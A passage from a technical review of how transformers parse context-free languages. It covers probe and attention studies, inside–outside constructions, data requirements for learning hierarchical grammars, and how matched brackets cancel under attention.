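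A second set of probes predicted where phrases end. On cfg3f, the relative network's vectors gave 99.8% accuracy at level 2, but the untrained network's also gave 99.4%, because hardly any tokens end a phrase that large. The lower levels are more informative. At level 5, the relative network's vectors gave 98.8% and the untrained network's gave 85.6%.

Allen-Zhu and Li then restricted the first probe to the vector at position i, or to that vector and its two neighbours. At the last token of a phrase, this was enough to read the phrase's nonterminal accurately from the GPT-style networks. This is expected because, under the causal mask, the last token is the first position where the network has access to the whole phrase, and predicting what may follow depends on which kind of phrase has just ended.

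Sometimes a network can't tell that a phrase has ended even at its last token, as with the middle pair in a a a a. In the seven-level grammars, it usually can tell at the last token or one token later. Local ambiguity in these grammars therefore often resolves quickly, so a network may not need to track many competing analyses for long.

The networks learned the small phrases first. After 2,500 training steps, the probe read level 4 from the relative network with 86.8% accuracy but level 2 with only 70.9%, barely above the untrained network. By the end of training, accuracy on level 2 had reached 93.3%. Similarly, the probe could read nonterminals near the top of the tree only from the later layers. Any bottom-up method, including dynamic programming, would produce this order.

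### Masked prediction

DeBERTa does better than the GPT-style networks on small phrases and much worse on large ones. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to DeBERTa's training task, which hides 15% of the tokens and leaves the rest visible on both sides. A network can usually recover a missing token by matching patterns in perhaps 20 neighbours, so the task does little to make it parse the whole string. GPT-style networks generate a string from left to right, so they must keep track of what they still have to complete.

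The explanation fits the scores, but the models being compared differ in architecture as well as task. DeBERTa also stored little information about large phrases at their last tokens. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a network that reads in both directions doesn't have to store the information there.

Garnier-Brun, Mezard and colleagues found in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* that encoder-only transformers, the family that includes DeBERTa, can approximate exact inference on tree-structured data when trained on masked prediction. However, all their trees had the same shape, so the networks didn't have to discover where phrases began and ended. The two results together suggest that masked training can produce hierarchical inference, and that DeBERTa's difficulty comes from long strings with hidden phrase boundaries.

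### Attention between phrase ends

If a network stores a phrase's nonterminal at the phrase's last token, combining two neighbouring phrases requires moving information from the end of the first to the end of the second. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for attention links between these positions.

The raw attention patterns don't show them clearly, because distance has the largest influence on the weights. Some heads favour nearby tokens and others favour distant ones, whatever the string contains. A head that favours nearby tokens will also favour the nearest phrase end, simply because it is near. To remove this effect, Allen-Zhu and Li computed each head's average weight for every distance and subtracted it:

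adjusted weight(j, i) = weight(j, i) − average weight over all pairs at distance j − i

Suppose a head gives 2% of its attention weight, on average, to the token 12 places back. If it gives 5% to the token at that distance in a particular string, the adjusted weight is +3 percentage points. Averaging the adjusted weights over many strings shows which kinds of token get more attention than is average for their distance.

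Tokens at the ends of phrases received extra attention, and the effect dropped sharply one token to either side. The extra attention was greatest when the attending token also ended a phrase, and among earlier phrase ends, the nearest received the most. This preference for the nearest phrase end held for phrases at the same level and at different levels, with different layers specialising in different levels.

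Moving i one token away from a phrase end reduced the adjusted weight a lot, but moving j reduced it less, so the preference was less precise for j. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that when the network reads token j, it may not yet have enough context to determine whether a phrase has ended there. By then it has read the tokens after i, so it can determine more reliably whether the earlier phrase ended at i.

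The subtraction removes only the effect of distance. In cfg3f, only one of the ten rules that produce tokens ends in a 3, while six begin with a 3. A head that gave little weight to the token 3 would therefore give extra weight to phrase ends without detecting any phrases. This wouldn't explain the preference for the nearest phrase end, but competition within the softmax might explain part of it. At a given distance, a phrase end that isn't the nearest has to share weight with nearer ones if the head favours phrase ends in general.

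### Matching the evidence to the recurrence

Dynamic programming uses a table of stored answers and a rule for combining them. Allen-Zhu and Li match the probe results to the table and the attention patterns to the rule.

In the worked example, the middle S spans 1 to 3 and the last A spans 3 to 4, and together they form X. If the network stores each phrase at its last token, S is at token 3, while A and X are both at token 4, so forming X requires token 4 to read from token 3. In general, combining DP(i, k, Q) with DP(k, j, R) requires position j to read from position k, where k is the nearest earlier phrase end at the same level. The heads give extra attention to just these links.

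Each table entry also records where its span begins, which the nonterminal probe doesn't test. The boundary probes supply that position because the phrases at each level in these grammars cover the string without gaps, so each begins where the previous one ended.

Generating a string needs a second table. Let DP₂(j, P) be true if P may come immediately after the first j tokens. Suppose there is a rule Q → R P. If Q may begin at position i, and R covers the span from i to j, then P may begin at j:

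DP₂(i, Q) and DP(i, j, R) together imply DP₂(j, P).

In the string a a a a, an S may begin at position 0. The first token is an A, and S → A X is a rule, so an X may begin at position 1. Here too, position j must read from position i, just before R began. Position i is often the end of a phrase at another level, which would explain why the extra attention also links different levels.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for features shared by every implementation of the algorithm rather than try to identify the one a network uses, which would be close to impossible. The algorithm can try split points in any order, stop early, and break three-symbol rules into two-symbol rules in different ways, and they estimate at least (n!) to the power of order n² implementations for a string of length n. Every implementation must establish the entries on the correct tree, which they call the "backbone" of the table,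 and must bring neighbouring entries together. They found signs of both, and in 2023 called this strong evidence that the networks "largely mimic dynamic programming".

### Other methods that would leave the same traces

Methods other than dynamic programming may also have the features that all dynamic programs share. For example, a network could identify small phrases from local patterns, wait a token or two when a pattern is ambiguous, and then group those phrases into larger ones. It would also hold the correct nonterminals at phrase ends and read from the nearest earlier ones, but it would select one analysis early and never build a table of alternatives.

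The unused entries could distinguish the two methods. For the string a a a a, a dynamic program stores an S for the first two tokens even though the final tree doesn't contain it. Allen-Zhu and Li probed only for the nonterminals of the correct tree, which both methods would store. Probing for phrases that are possible locally but absent from the correct tree would be more informative, especially at positions before the tokens that rule them out. If the network keeps a table, these entries should be readable at those positions and should stop affecting its predictions after those tokens.

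The probe results also come only from grammars in which a whole string usually has one tree. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on other grammars where strings can have several trees, and the networks generated these strings with good accuracy. But Allen-Zhu and Li couldn't run the same probes on them, because a token no longer had a single correct nonterminal to predict. Storing and summing alternatives matters most for these strings. The probes succeeded on another family of grammars with unbalanced trees, chosen so that the parse was mostly unique, which shows that the findings don't depend on all the tokens being at the same depth. That replication is useful because Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once, to leave computing time for more grammars and designs.

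The uniform-attention network's heads always average over the same windows, so they cannot give extra weight to the nearest phrase end. Yet the network outperforms the standard GPT on the harder grammars, and probes recover nonterminals from it as accurately as from the relative network. Either a network can run the dynamic-programming algorithm without the attention links that are supposed to carry out the combining step, or it can pass the probe test without running the algorithm.

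Fixed averages could be useful. Subtracting the total over the last 31 tokens from the total over the last 63 leaves the total for the tokens 32 to 63 places back. The uniform network can't isolate one of those 32 tokens by attention, but the MLPs in earlier layers could write large vectors at phrase ends and small ones elsewhere, so that the total mostly reflects the phrase ends. Such a network could combine phrases without selecting any single one, though it would blur their exact order and position.

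Allen-Zhu and Li's answer is that attention based on position does a lot of the work but isn't sufficient, since the relative network still does better. The distance-only network is the best comparison for this purpose, because it is the relative network with token content removed from the attention scores. (The standard GPT has the additional handicap of absolute positions, and the uniform network is wider, with 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.)

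Another of their experiments shows where attention to content makes a large difference. They replaced each of the three tokens in an easier grammar, cfg3i, with a word chosen at random from that token's set, much as "noun" stands for many nouns. There were 90 words in all. In one version the three sets were separate and every word in a set was equally likely. In another the sets overlapped and the words had unequal probabilities, so a word didn't always reveal which token it stood for. The table gives the percentage of strings generated from scratch that were correct.

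| Network | Separate sets | Overlapping sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT | 98.7 | 75.2 |
| Relative | 99.3 | 92.9 |
| Rotary | 99.2 | 84.9 |
| Distance-only | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Uniform | 99.7 | 64.4 |

With separate sets, the network's word embeddings grouped the words by token, and all five designs did almost equally well. With overlapping sets, the uniform network fell below the standard GPT, and the relative network beat the distance-only one by about ten points. This is evidence that selective attention helps resolve ambiguity, but it doesn't settle what selective attention does on cfg3f. The advantage also isn't general, since every design scored close to 100% when the overlapping sets were drawn from 300 words.

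The published version of the paper gives the uniform network more prominence. In it, Allen-Zhu and Li call uniform attention "surprisingly effective" and describe attention patterns that align with the information flow of dynamic-programming parsers. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), builds on this idea by introducing Canon layers, which add to each token a weighted sum of the vectors of nearby tokens, and reports that they improve several architectures. These improvements are evidence that local mixing is useful in general, but they have little bearing on how the original networks parsed.

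The networks' behaviour on faulty input doesn't settle the question either. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced tokens in a prefix at random, each with 15% probability, and checked whether the network's continuation would have fitted the original prefix. Networks trained on clean strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Training on data with errors raised this to 60–82%, depending on the kind of error, when the network chose its most probable tokens. When it sampled from its full distribution, it continued faulty prefixes with further mistakes. A strict true-or-false table would contain no complete analysis of a faulty prefix, so the networks must be doing something more tolerant, but a probabilistic parser could also tolerate errors.

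### Follow-up studies

Later papers describe the 2023 findings differently. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) cites them as showing that transformers approximately run the first, bottom-up half of the inside–outside algorithm, but leaving open how training finds it. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, write that studies of this kind "largely stop short of mechanistically explaining how models internalize structure". The second description is closer to the evidence. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers that run the bottom-up algorithm, but this doesn't show that training finds suitable weights.

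The closest experimental follow-up is Parley (2026), *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*. Parley used random grammars with three layers of rules and eight symbols per level, in which each phrase has two or three parts. The network had to predict the last token of a string from all the preceding ones. Parley tested it on 27-token strings, in which every phrase has three parts. Only about one in 8,000 training strings has this shape, so the network had to generalise to a tree it had almost never encountered in training.

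Parley's main advance is calculating how well a network should predict with different amounts of grammatical knowledge. Suppose the network uses only the last three tokens. They may form one three-part phrase, or the last two may form a phrase while the first belongs to the preceding phrase. The network can't distinguish these cases, which raises the expected loss from about 0.69 to about 1.21. If it recognises that the three tokens before them form a complete phrase, it can usually rule out the second possibility, and the loss should fall back to about 0.69. Knowing more layers of rules should lower the loss further.

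During training, the loss moved through plateaus at these levels. At each stage, a linear probe could for the first time read the nonterminal that the network needed according to the calculation. The nonterminal for the three-token phrase just before the final one became readable first, then the one for the phrase before that, and finally the one for the nine-token phrase at the start of the string. Parley read each from the phrase's last token, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done. In the bracket networks of Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, the readable quantities and the accuracy had nearly all reached their final levels together, so their timing revealed little. Parley's separate stages make it more likely that the network uses what the probes find, although the drops in loss and the probes' success could still both depend on some third change in the network.

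Parley also traced the computation through the layers. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, the nonterminal of the nine-token phrase became readable around the middle layers, and the prediction of the last token improved gradually over the second half. This fits a parser that first builds phrases from the tokens upwards and then uses the larger phrases to narrow down the last token. In networks trained on a single tree shape, with three layers for three levels of rules, the best possible prediction for each stage was readable after the corresponding layer. Three-layer networks trained on varied shapes never reached the final plateau, even after about ten million steps, so discovering the shape of the tree seems to require extra depth.

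Like the 2023 study, Parley's main analysis probes for the correct phrases without altering the network's vectors or attention. Two interventions from the bracket experiments would carry over directly. The first is to cut the links from each phrase end to the nearest earlier phrase end and compare the damage with that from cutting other links of equal weight. The second is to replace the vector at a phrase end with one from a phrase of a different type and check whether the predictions change as the grammar requires.

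The first experiment might understate the importance of the links. Rohweder and colleagues found that transformers trained on data from hierarchical grammars show self-repair, in which later components compensate when an experimenter removes an earlier one. Their grammars were context-sensitive, a more powerful class than the context-free ones here. If parsing networks behave the same way, cutting the phrase-end links could leave accuracy almost unchanged even though the intact network relies on them.

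## What parsing requires of a transformer and what training finds

Theorists have worked out the ideal predictions for an ambiguous grammar and the network size needed to compute them by parsing. Whether training finds such a network is a separate question, as is whether a trained network that predicts well does so by parsing.

### Inside and outside probabilities

The number that a probabilistic parser stores for each span and nonterminal is an inside probability. α(i, j, P) is the probability that the nonterminal P, once chosen, produces exactly the tokens between gaps i and j. For a single token, it is the probability of the rule that rewrites P as that token. For a longer span,

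α(i, j, P) = Σ Pr(P → Q R) · α(i, k, Q) · α(k, j, R),

where the sum runs over all rules P → Q R and all split points k.

The outside probability β(i, j, P) covers the rest of the string. It is the probability that the start symbol produces everything before gap i, then P, then everything after gap j. For a string of n tokens, β(0, n, S) is 1. For shorter spans, P may be the right or the left part of a larger phrase Q, so

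β(i, j, P) = Σ Pr(Q → R P) · α(h, i, R) · β(h, j, Q) + Σ Pr(Q → P R) · α(j, k, R) · β(i, k, Q),

with h ranging over the gaps before i, and k over the gaps after j. The inside–outside algorithm works up from short spans to long ones, then back down. Multiplying α by β and dividing by the probability of the whole string gives the probability that P covers that span in the string's tree.

Here is a small grammar with nouns (N), verbs (V), modal verbs (M) and verb phrases (VP).

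```
S  → N VP  1.0       N → they 0.5 | fish 0.5
VP → V N   0.6       V → eat 0.6 | can 0.2 | fish 0.2
VP → M V   0.4       M → can 0.5 | may 0.5
```

"They can fish" has two parse trees, because "can" may be a modal verb or a verb meaning "put into cans". The inside probability of VP over the last two words is the sum over both trees, 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Hiding the middle word leaves "they ? fish". The outside probability of V in the gap is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, from the rule VP → V N, "fish" as a noun and "they" as a noun. For M it is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04, because "fish" must now be a verb. The hidden word is a verb with probability 0.15/0.19, or 79%, and a modal with probability 21%. Multiplying these by the word probabilities gives the best possible guess at the hidden word.

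| Hidden word | As a verb | As a modal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 0.474 | 0 | 0.474 |
| can | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.263 |
| fish | 0.158 | 0 | 0.158 |
| may | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

In general, if the hidden token is number i,

Pr(w | the other tokens) = Σ Pr(P → w) · β(i − 1, i, P) / Σ β(i − 1, i, Q),

where P and Q range over the nonterminals that produce single words. Zhao and colleagues use this formula to prove that the inside–outside algorithm reaches the lowest possible loss in masked-token prediction, since cross-entropy is lowest when a network outputs the true conditional probabilities. When training hides 15% of the tokens at once, the proof treats the mask as one more word, which every word-producing nonterminal generates 15% of the time. The masked sentences then come from a slightly larger grammar, to which the same algorithm applies.

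A yes-or-no parser couldn't do this, because it would determine only that all four words are possible. But the theorem is only about the output. Any other method that produces the same probabilities has the same loss, so the theorem doesn't show that training would favor this method.

### The size of a network that runs it

Zhao and colleagues also wrote out weights for a transformer without a causal mask that computes every inside and outside probability for sentences of up to n words. The transformer has 2n − 1 layers. The first handles spans of two words, the second handles spans of three, and so on up to layer n − 1, which handles the whole sentence. The next layer prepares the outside probabilities, and the remaining n − 1 layers compute them for shorter and shorter spans, down to single words.

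Each layer has one attention head per nonterminal. In the more compact of two versions, the vector at position j holds the inside probabilities of all spans that end there. To compute α(i, j, P), position j attends to every split point k. The query matrix contains the rule probabilities, so the score for k is the sum of Pr(P → Q R) · α(i, k, Q) · α(k, j, R) over the rules, and adding these scores over all k gives α(i, j, P). The construction must replace softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves the others unchanged, because softmax forces the weights to sum to one, which would erase the total.

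For a 25-word sentence and an English grammar learned from the Penn Treebank with 1,600 nonterminals, this comes to 49 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and about 80,000 dimensions. BERT, a widely used network trained on masked-token prediction, has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 dimensions.

Most of the nonterminals can be dropped, because a few kinds of phrase make up most of the phrases in English text. Zhao and colleagues kept the 45 most frequent nonterminals for single words and varied the number for longer phrases. They measured parsing by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found. They measured prediction by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

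| Phrase nonterminals kept | Heads per layer | F1 (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,600 | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 75.4 | 54.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 71.9 | 55.2 |
| 20, compressed | 15 | 71.3 | 55.5 |
| 20, compressed | 10 | 65.3 | 57.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 60.3 | 59.6 |

The compressed versions work because the probabilities of different nonterminals tend to vary together. Fifteen heads compute 15 weighted combinations of the 20 probabilities, and a linear map then recovers approximate values for all 20. Each span length has its own set of combinations, and a single set for all lengths works less well.

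The network has 15 heads and 1,275 dimensions, which is close to BERT in width. But it needs 51 layers to parse a 25-word sentence, and Zhao and colleagues don't know how to reduce that number. A 12-layer network that parses sentences of this length can't be working through the span lengths one layer at a time.

### What probes found in trained networks

Zhao and colleagues trained several RoBERTa-style networks, a variant of BERT, on ten million sentences generated by the English grammar. The grammar chooses words without regard to meaning, so neither the networks nor the probe could use meaning to predict a sentence's structure.

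A small neural probe recovered parse trees from the best layer of a 12-layer network with an F1 of 73.7%. The exact algorithm scored 81.6%, and the same kind of probe scored 39.1% on the initial embeddings. A three-layer network did almost as well as the 12-layer one, at 72.6%. However, a probe that saw only the initial embeddings of three neighbouring words reached 62.7%, which makes these scores less impressive. Most phrases in a tree are short, and adjacent words are often enough to identify them.

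Another set of probes tests for the algorithm more directly, by predicting the probability that a span is a phrase from the last-layer vectors of its first and last words. As a control, Zhao and colleagues trained the same probes to predict a random number assigned to each pair of words. A probe that succeeds at this may be memorising word pairs. The table shows the correlations for the 12-layer network on Penn Treebank sentences.

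| Span length | Linear probe | Linear, random labels | Neural probe | Neural, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

This is good evidence for spans of two or three words. For ten-word spans, the linear probe fits random labels better than real ones, and the neural probe's advantage is small. The neural probe also ranks these spans poorly (a rank correlation of 0.43). It picks out the few likely phrases but can't order the unlikely ones.

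These probes are also limited by their target, α multiplied by β, which is the end result of the algorithm and not one of its steps. The product is zero for any phrase that the rest of the string rules out, such as the S over the first two tokens of a a a a, so these probes, like Allen-Zhu and Li's, can't show whether a network ever considered such phrases.

Attention patterns fit the construction only loosely. Several heads in the first layer attend to tokens less than three places away on average, and some heads in later layers attend to tokens more than 12 places away, which is consistent with later layers processing longer phrases. But the construction handles one span length per layer, while heads in the same layer of the trained networks cover quite different distances. Zhao and colleagues accept that their networks may use "some mechanism far from the Inside-Outside algorithm" that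 happens to produce similar information.

### Recognition in a logarithmic number of rounds

A parser that handles one span length at a time needs about n rounds for a string of length n. Jerad and colleagues prove that a transformer can recognise any context-free language in a number of rounds proportional to log n, provided it has enough storage. Their transformer repeats one block of layers more often for longer inputs and uses the vectors of blank padding tokens after the string as storage. Some repetition is probably unavoidable, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't recognise every regular language unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, although it can handle Dyck languages.

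The speed comes from cutting the parse tree in the middle instead of building it from the bottom. Under the four-rule grammar, the tree for a 100-letter palindrome is a chain of 50 nested S's, which a bottom-up parser would build one after another. The transformer can check at the same time whether the middle 50 letters form an S and whether the outer 50 would form an S if the gap between them held one. It then cuts each half again. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces each with at most about half the nodes, so the number of rounds grows only with log n.

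This approach needs about n⁶ padding tokens for storage. A phrase with a gap in it has four endpoints, so there are about n⁴ such phrases, and each can be cut next in about n² places.

If a grammar is unambiguous, meaning no string has more than one tree, the transformer doesn't need phrases with gaps. It keeps a list of the ordinary phrases it has confirmed. If one half of a possible phrase is on the list, the phrase depends only on the other half, and the transformer records a link from the phrase to that half. It confirms a phrase when a chain of links leads from that phrase to one on the list. Because the grammar is unambiguous, there is at most one chain between any two phrases, so the links leading from a phrase form a tree, and the transformer can follow them all in about log n steps. It updates the list about log n times and needs one padding token for each of the roughly n³ possible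 links. If the grammar is also linear, meaning no rule has more than one nonterminal on the right, a single update is enough.

| Grammar | Repetitions of the block | Padding tokens | Padding for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | log n | n⁶ | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Unambiguous | log² n | n³ | 1,000,000 |
| Unambiguous and linear | log n | n² | 10,000 |

All the entries leave out constant factors. The palindrome grammar belongs in the bottom row, but adding S → S S makes it ambiguous and moves it to the top one. The proofs assume that a head averages over only its highest-scoring positions, that numbers have about log n bits, and that some heads have a causal mask while others don't. If every head has the mask, the padding grows by another factor of n. The proofs show only that these resources are enough, so a different construction might need fewer.

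Networks that could represent a solution did not reliably learn it in training. For Boolean formulas written with each operator after its arguments, log n repetitions are provably enough without padding. The best of five trained networks with this design classified 75% of test strings correctly, compared with 67% for the best fixed-depth network. On palindromes, repetition and padding together raised the best score only from 68% to 72%, though the padding was proportional to n instead of n².

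### One layer per level of grammar

The layers can also correspond to levels of the grammar instead of span lengths. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* gives such a construction for next-token prediction. The construction covers grammars without recursion, in which every branch of the tree has the same depth d and all the rules for a given nonterminal have the same number of symbols on the right.

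In each layer, an attention head reads from fixed positions, chosen so that they hold the parts of one phrase. The MLP then works as a lookup table, with one neuron for each grammar rule at that level. If the parts match the right-hand side of a rule, the MLP writes the nonterminal on the left-hand side into an unused coordinate of the residual stream, where the next layer can use it as part of a larger phrase. After d such layers, another 5d + 7 MLP layers compute which words may come next.

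For 729-token strings from six levels of three-part rules, the inside–outside construction would need 1,457 layers, while this construction needs six attention layers and 37 extra MLP layers. It also solves an easier problem, because the network must put almost no probability on illegal words but need not give legal words their correct probabilities.

The construction's main drawback is its reliance on fixed positions. The positions of a phrase's parts depend on the shape of the tree, so every layer needs a separate head for every possible shape. If phrases with two and three parts can occur in any combination, there are 12 shapes with two levels of rules, 1,872 with three and about 6.6 billion with four. Because it has a head for every shape, the construction avoids the hard part of parsing, which is finding where phrases begin and end. The paper acknowledges that its bounds are not tight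 for real corpora such as the Penn Treebank.

### What correlations reveal to a learner

None of these constructions explains how training could discover nonterminals, which never appear in the data. One possible signal is that different strings generated by the same nonterminal occur in the same contexts.

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for random grammars in which every phrase has the same number of parts, s. All the strings have the same tree shape, so the learner doesn't have to find phrase boundaries. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely rules, drawn at random so that no two symbols share an expansion. The network predicts the last token from all the others.

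Suppose a hidden symbol X can produce either the pair "a b" or the pair "c d". Once X is fixed, the choice of pair doesn't affect the rest of the string, so both pairs have the same correlations with the last token. A learner that groups pairs with matching correlations has in effect found X. It can then treat the groups as symbols and repeat the procedure one level up.

With limited data, sampling noise hides the weaker correlations. The squared correlation shrinks by a factor of m for every link in the tree between the hidden symbol and the last token, while the variance of the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of training strings. The correlation becomes detectable at about

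v · m^(2ℓ + 1) / (1 − f)

strings, where f is the fraction of possible expansions that the grammar uses. ℓ is 1 for the phrase nearest to the last token's own, and each increase by 1 extends the useful context by a factor of s.

A convolutional network should need less training data because it slides the same small filters along the whole string. Once it recognises a phrase in one place, it recognises that phrase everywhere, so it can correlate the last token with hidden symbols, which are closer to that token in the tree than raw tokens are. The exponent then falls from 2ℓ + 1 to ℓ + 2. For s = 2, m = 4 and v = 16, the formulas give these orders of magnitude.

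| ℓ | Useful context (tokens) | Strings, transformer | Strings, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 8 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 16 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

In the experiments, the loss of four-layer transformers fell in steps, each near the lowest possible when predicting from the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The loss fell at the predicted rate for several values of m and v, and convolutional networks improved faster, also as predicted. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained networks with local filters that could differ between positions. These kept up with the convolutional networks for two steps and then slowed to the transformers' rate, which suggests that the convolutional networks improved faster because they share filters across positions.

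They also measured how the transformer's last-layer vectors responded to two kinds of change in the input. One replaced a hidden symbol and therefore all the tokens below it. The other kept the symbol but applied a different rule to it, so only the tokens below it changed. As training reached each level, the vectors became sensitive to replaced symbols at that level and almost stopped responding to changes of rule. So the networks came to represent the hidden symbols in the order the theory predicts, though the test doesn't show how they compute them.

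### When the tree has to be found as well

*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* extends the theory to grammars whose trees vary in shape, because each symbol has m₂ rules with two parts and m₃ rules with three. The network's task also changes to predicting the symbol at the top of the tree from the whole string.

The learning algorithm measures the covariance between that top symbol and each pair or triple of adjacent tokens, averaged over all positions. Two adjacent tokens may form a phrase, belong to a three-part phrase, or straddle a boundary between phrases. With a large vocabulary, pairs that don't form a phrase have little covariance with the top symbol, so the pairs with large covariances are real phrases, and those with matching covariances have the same parent. A triple can have a large covariance just because it contains a real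 pair, so the algorithm subtracts the pairs' contribution before it assigns triples to parents. It then uses the rules it has found to mark every possible phrase in the training strings, including some false ones, and repeats the procedure with adjacent phrases in place of tokens.

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart prove that this recovers the rules, given exact covariances and a large enough vocabulary. For a grammar with L levels, in which a symbol uses a two-part rule with probability p, the number of training strings needed is on the order of

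(2/p²)^(L − 1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L − 1).

With p = 1/2, each additional level multiplies the data required by 8m₂. Each level also makes the typical string 2.5 times longer, so the data requirement grows as a power of the string's length rather than exponentially.

The conjecture is that neural networks need the same amount of training data, and the researchers tested it by training networks on grammars with different vocabulary sizes. When they divided the number of training strings by the predicted requirement, the learning curves coincided. For convolutional networks, this held at low and intermediate ambiguity. At high ambiguity, the results were still consistent with the prediction, and the loss levelled off at the lowest value that exact parsing allows.

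The transformers' curves also coincided, but only in the low-ambiguity setting, where each symbol has a single two-part rule (m₂ = 1). Results from that setting don't show how the data requirement grows with m₂, or how transformers learn when false phrases are common. Matching data requirements are also indirect evidence about the method transformers use, because any other procedure that relies on the same covariances would need about as many strings.

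What training can find depends heavily on these correlations. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart cite an earlier result that, for grammars with a single tree shape, learning becomes virtually impossible if the rules are chosen to make the useful correlations vanish. Such a grammar is no harder to represent, because with one tree shape the bounded-depth construction needs only one attention head per layer, whatever the rules are.

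## Equally accurate models with different attention patterns

A network can work out the type of the bracket on top of the stack by averaging over all the brackets so far, as the counting networks do, provided that each matched pair cancels in the average. It doesn't have to find the top bracket itself. In 2023 Wen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the second attention layer needs only this cancellation for perfect accuracy, so its attention pattern can otherwise take almost any form. The networks they trained also had varied attention patterns, whereas nearly all the networks that Sharma and colleagues trained in 2026 attended to the top of the stack.

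### Cancelling matched brackets

An opening bracket of type t at depth d gets the vector a(t, d), which has a 1 in a coordinate reserved for that type and depth and 0 elsewhere. Each closing bracket gets the negative of its partner's vector. The network can form these vectors once its first layer has computed depth, because a closing bracket has the same type as its partner, and the partner's depth is one more than the depth after the pair closes. Here are the vectors for `( ) [ { }`.

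| Position | Token | Vector | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | +a(round, 1) | a(round, 1) |
| 2 | `)` | −a(round, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | `[` | +a(square, 1) | a(square, 1) |
| 4 | `{` | +a(curly, 2) | a(square, 1) + a(curly, 2) |
| 5 | `}` | −a(curly, 2) | a(square, 1) |

A second-layer head with uniform attention outputs the sum divided by the position, which is a(square, 1)/5 at position 5. Layer normalisation removes the factor of 1/5. The residual stream at position 5 also holds the current depth, 1, which the MLP uses to identify the open bracket at that depth as square and predict `]`. At position 4 the sum contains both open brackets, and the MLP uses the depth of 2 to select the curly one.

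The head therefore retrieves the whole stack as a sum, and the MLP selects the top. In the lookup of Yao and colleagues, the head selects the top itself. A reader would learn nothing about brackets from the averaging network's attention patterns alone, because every row of the table is uniform.

The attention doesn't have to be uniform either. If a head gives brackets at depth 1 four times the weight of those at depth 2, each pair still cancels because both of its brackets get equal weight. If a head gives every closing bracket twice the weight of an opening one, the pairs cancel as long as the closing brackets' vectors are half as long as the opening brackets'. These are the weights at position 5, with a stack-like head for comparison.

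| Token | Uniform | Favours depth 1 | Favours closing brackets | Stack-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| `)` | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| `[` | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1 |
| `{` | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0 |
| `}` | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0 |

All four heads output a positive multiple of a(square, 1), which layer normalisation scales to the same vector.

### The balance condition

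Wen and colleagues prove a theorem about this for two-layer networks. They assume that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the token's type and depth, and that layer normalisation rescales the second layer's attention output before the residual stream is added back. They also require the network to give the right next-token probabilities for bounded Dyck strings of every length, with at least two types of bracket.

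Let x be the first-layer vector of an opening bracket and x′ that of its closing partner. Let y and z be the first-layer vectors of any two closing brackets that leave something on the stack. These are the positions where the network has to recall an earlier bracket. With the second layer's query and key matrices W_Q and W_K, the score that y gives to x is score(y, x) = (W_K x)ᵀ(W_Q y), leaving out the usual constant. The balance condition is

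(x − x′)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (y − z) = 0,

which is the same as

score(y, x) − score(y, x′) = score(z, x) − score(z, x′).

After the softmax, the ratio between the weights on the opening bracket and its partner is the exponential of this difference. The condition therefore requires this ratio to be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair, though it can differ between pairs of different types or depths. It does not restrict how much weight one pair gets compared with another, which is why so many patterns are possible.

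The proof that the condition is necessary borrows an idea from the pumping lemma. According to the lemma, every long enough string in a regular language has a section that one can repeat any number of times without leaving the language. In a bracket string, a matched pair is such a section.

1. Take two prefixes that end in the same token at the same depth but need different continuations, such as `( [ ]` and `[ [ ]`. The next closing bracket is `)` for one and `]` for the other. The last token has the same first-layer vector y in both, so the network can tell them apart only through the second layer's attention.
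2. Put n copies of a matched pair, such as `( )`, in front of each prefix. The right predictions don't change, and neither do the first-layer vectors of the original tokens.
3. Before the softmax divides by the total, each added pair contributes the same vector to the head's output: r = exp(score(y, x)) W_V x + exp(score(y, x′)) W_V x′, where W_V is the value matrix. If the original tokens contribute u₁ in one prefix and u₂ in the other, the totals are u₁ + nr and u₂ + nr. Layer normalisation makes the division irrelevant.
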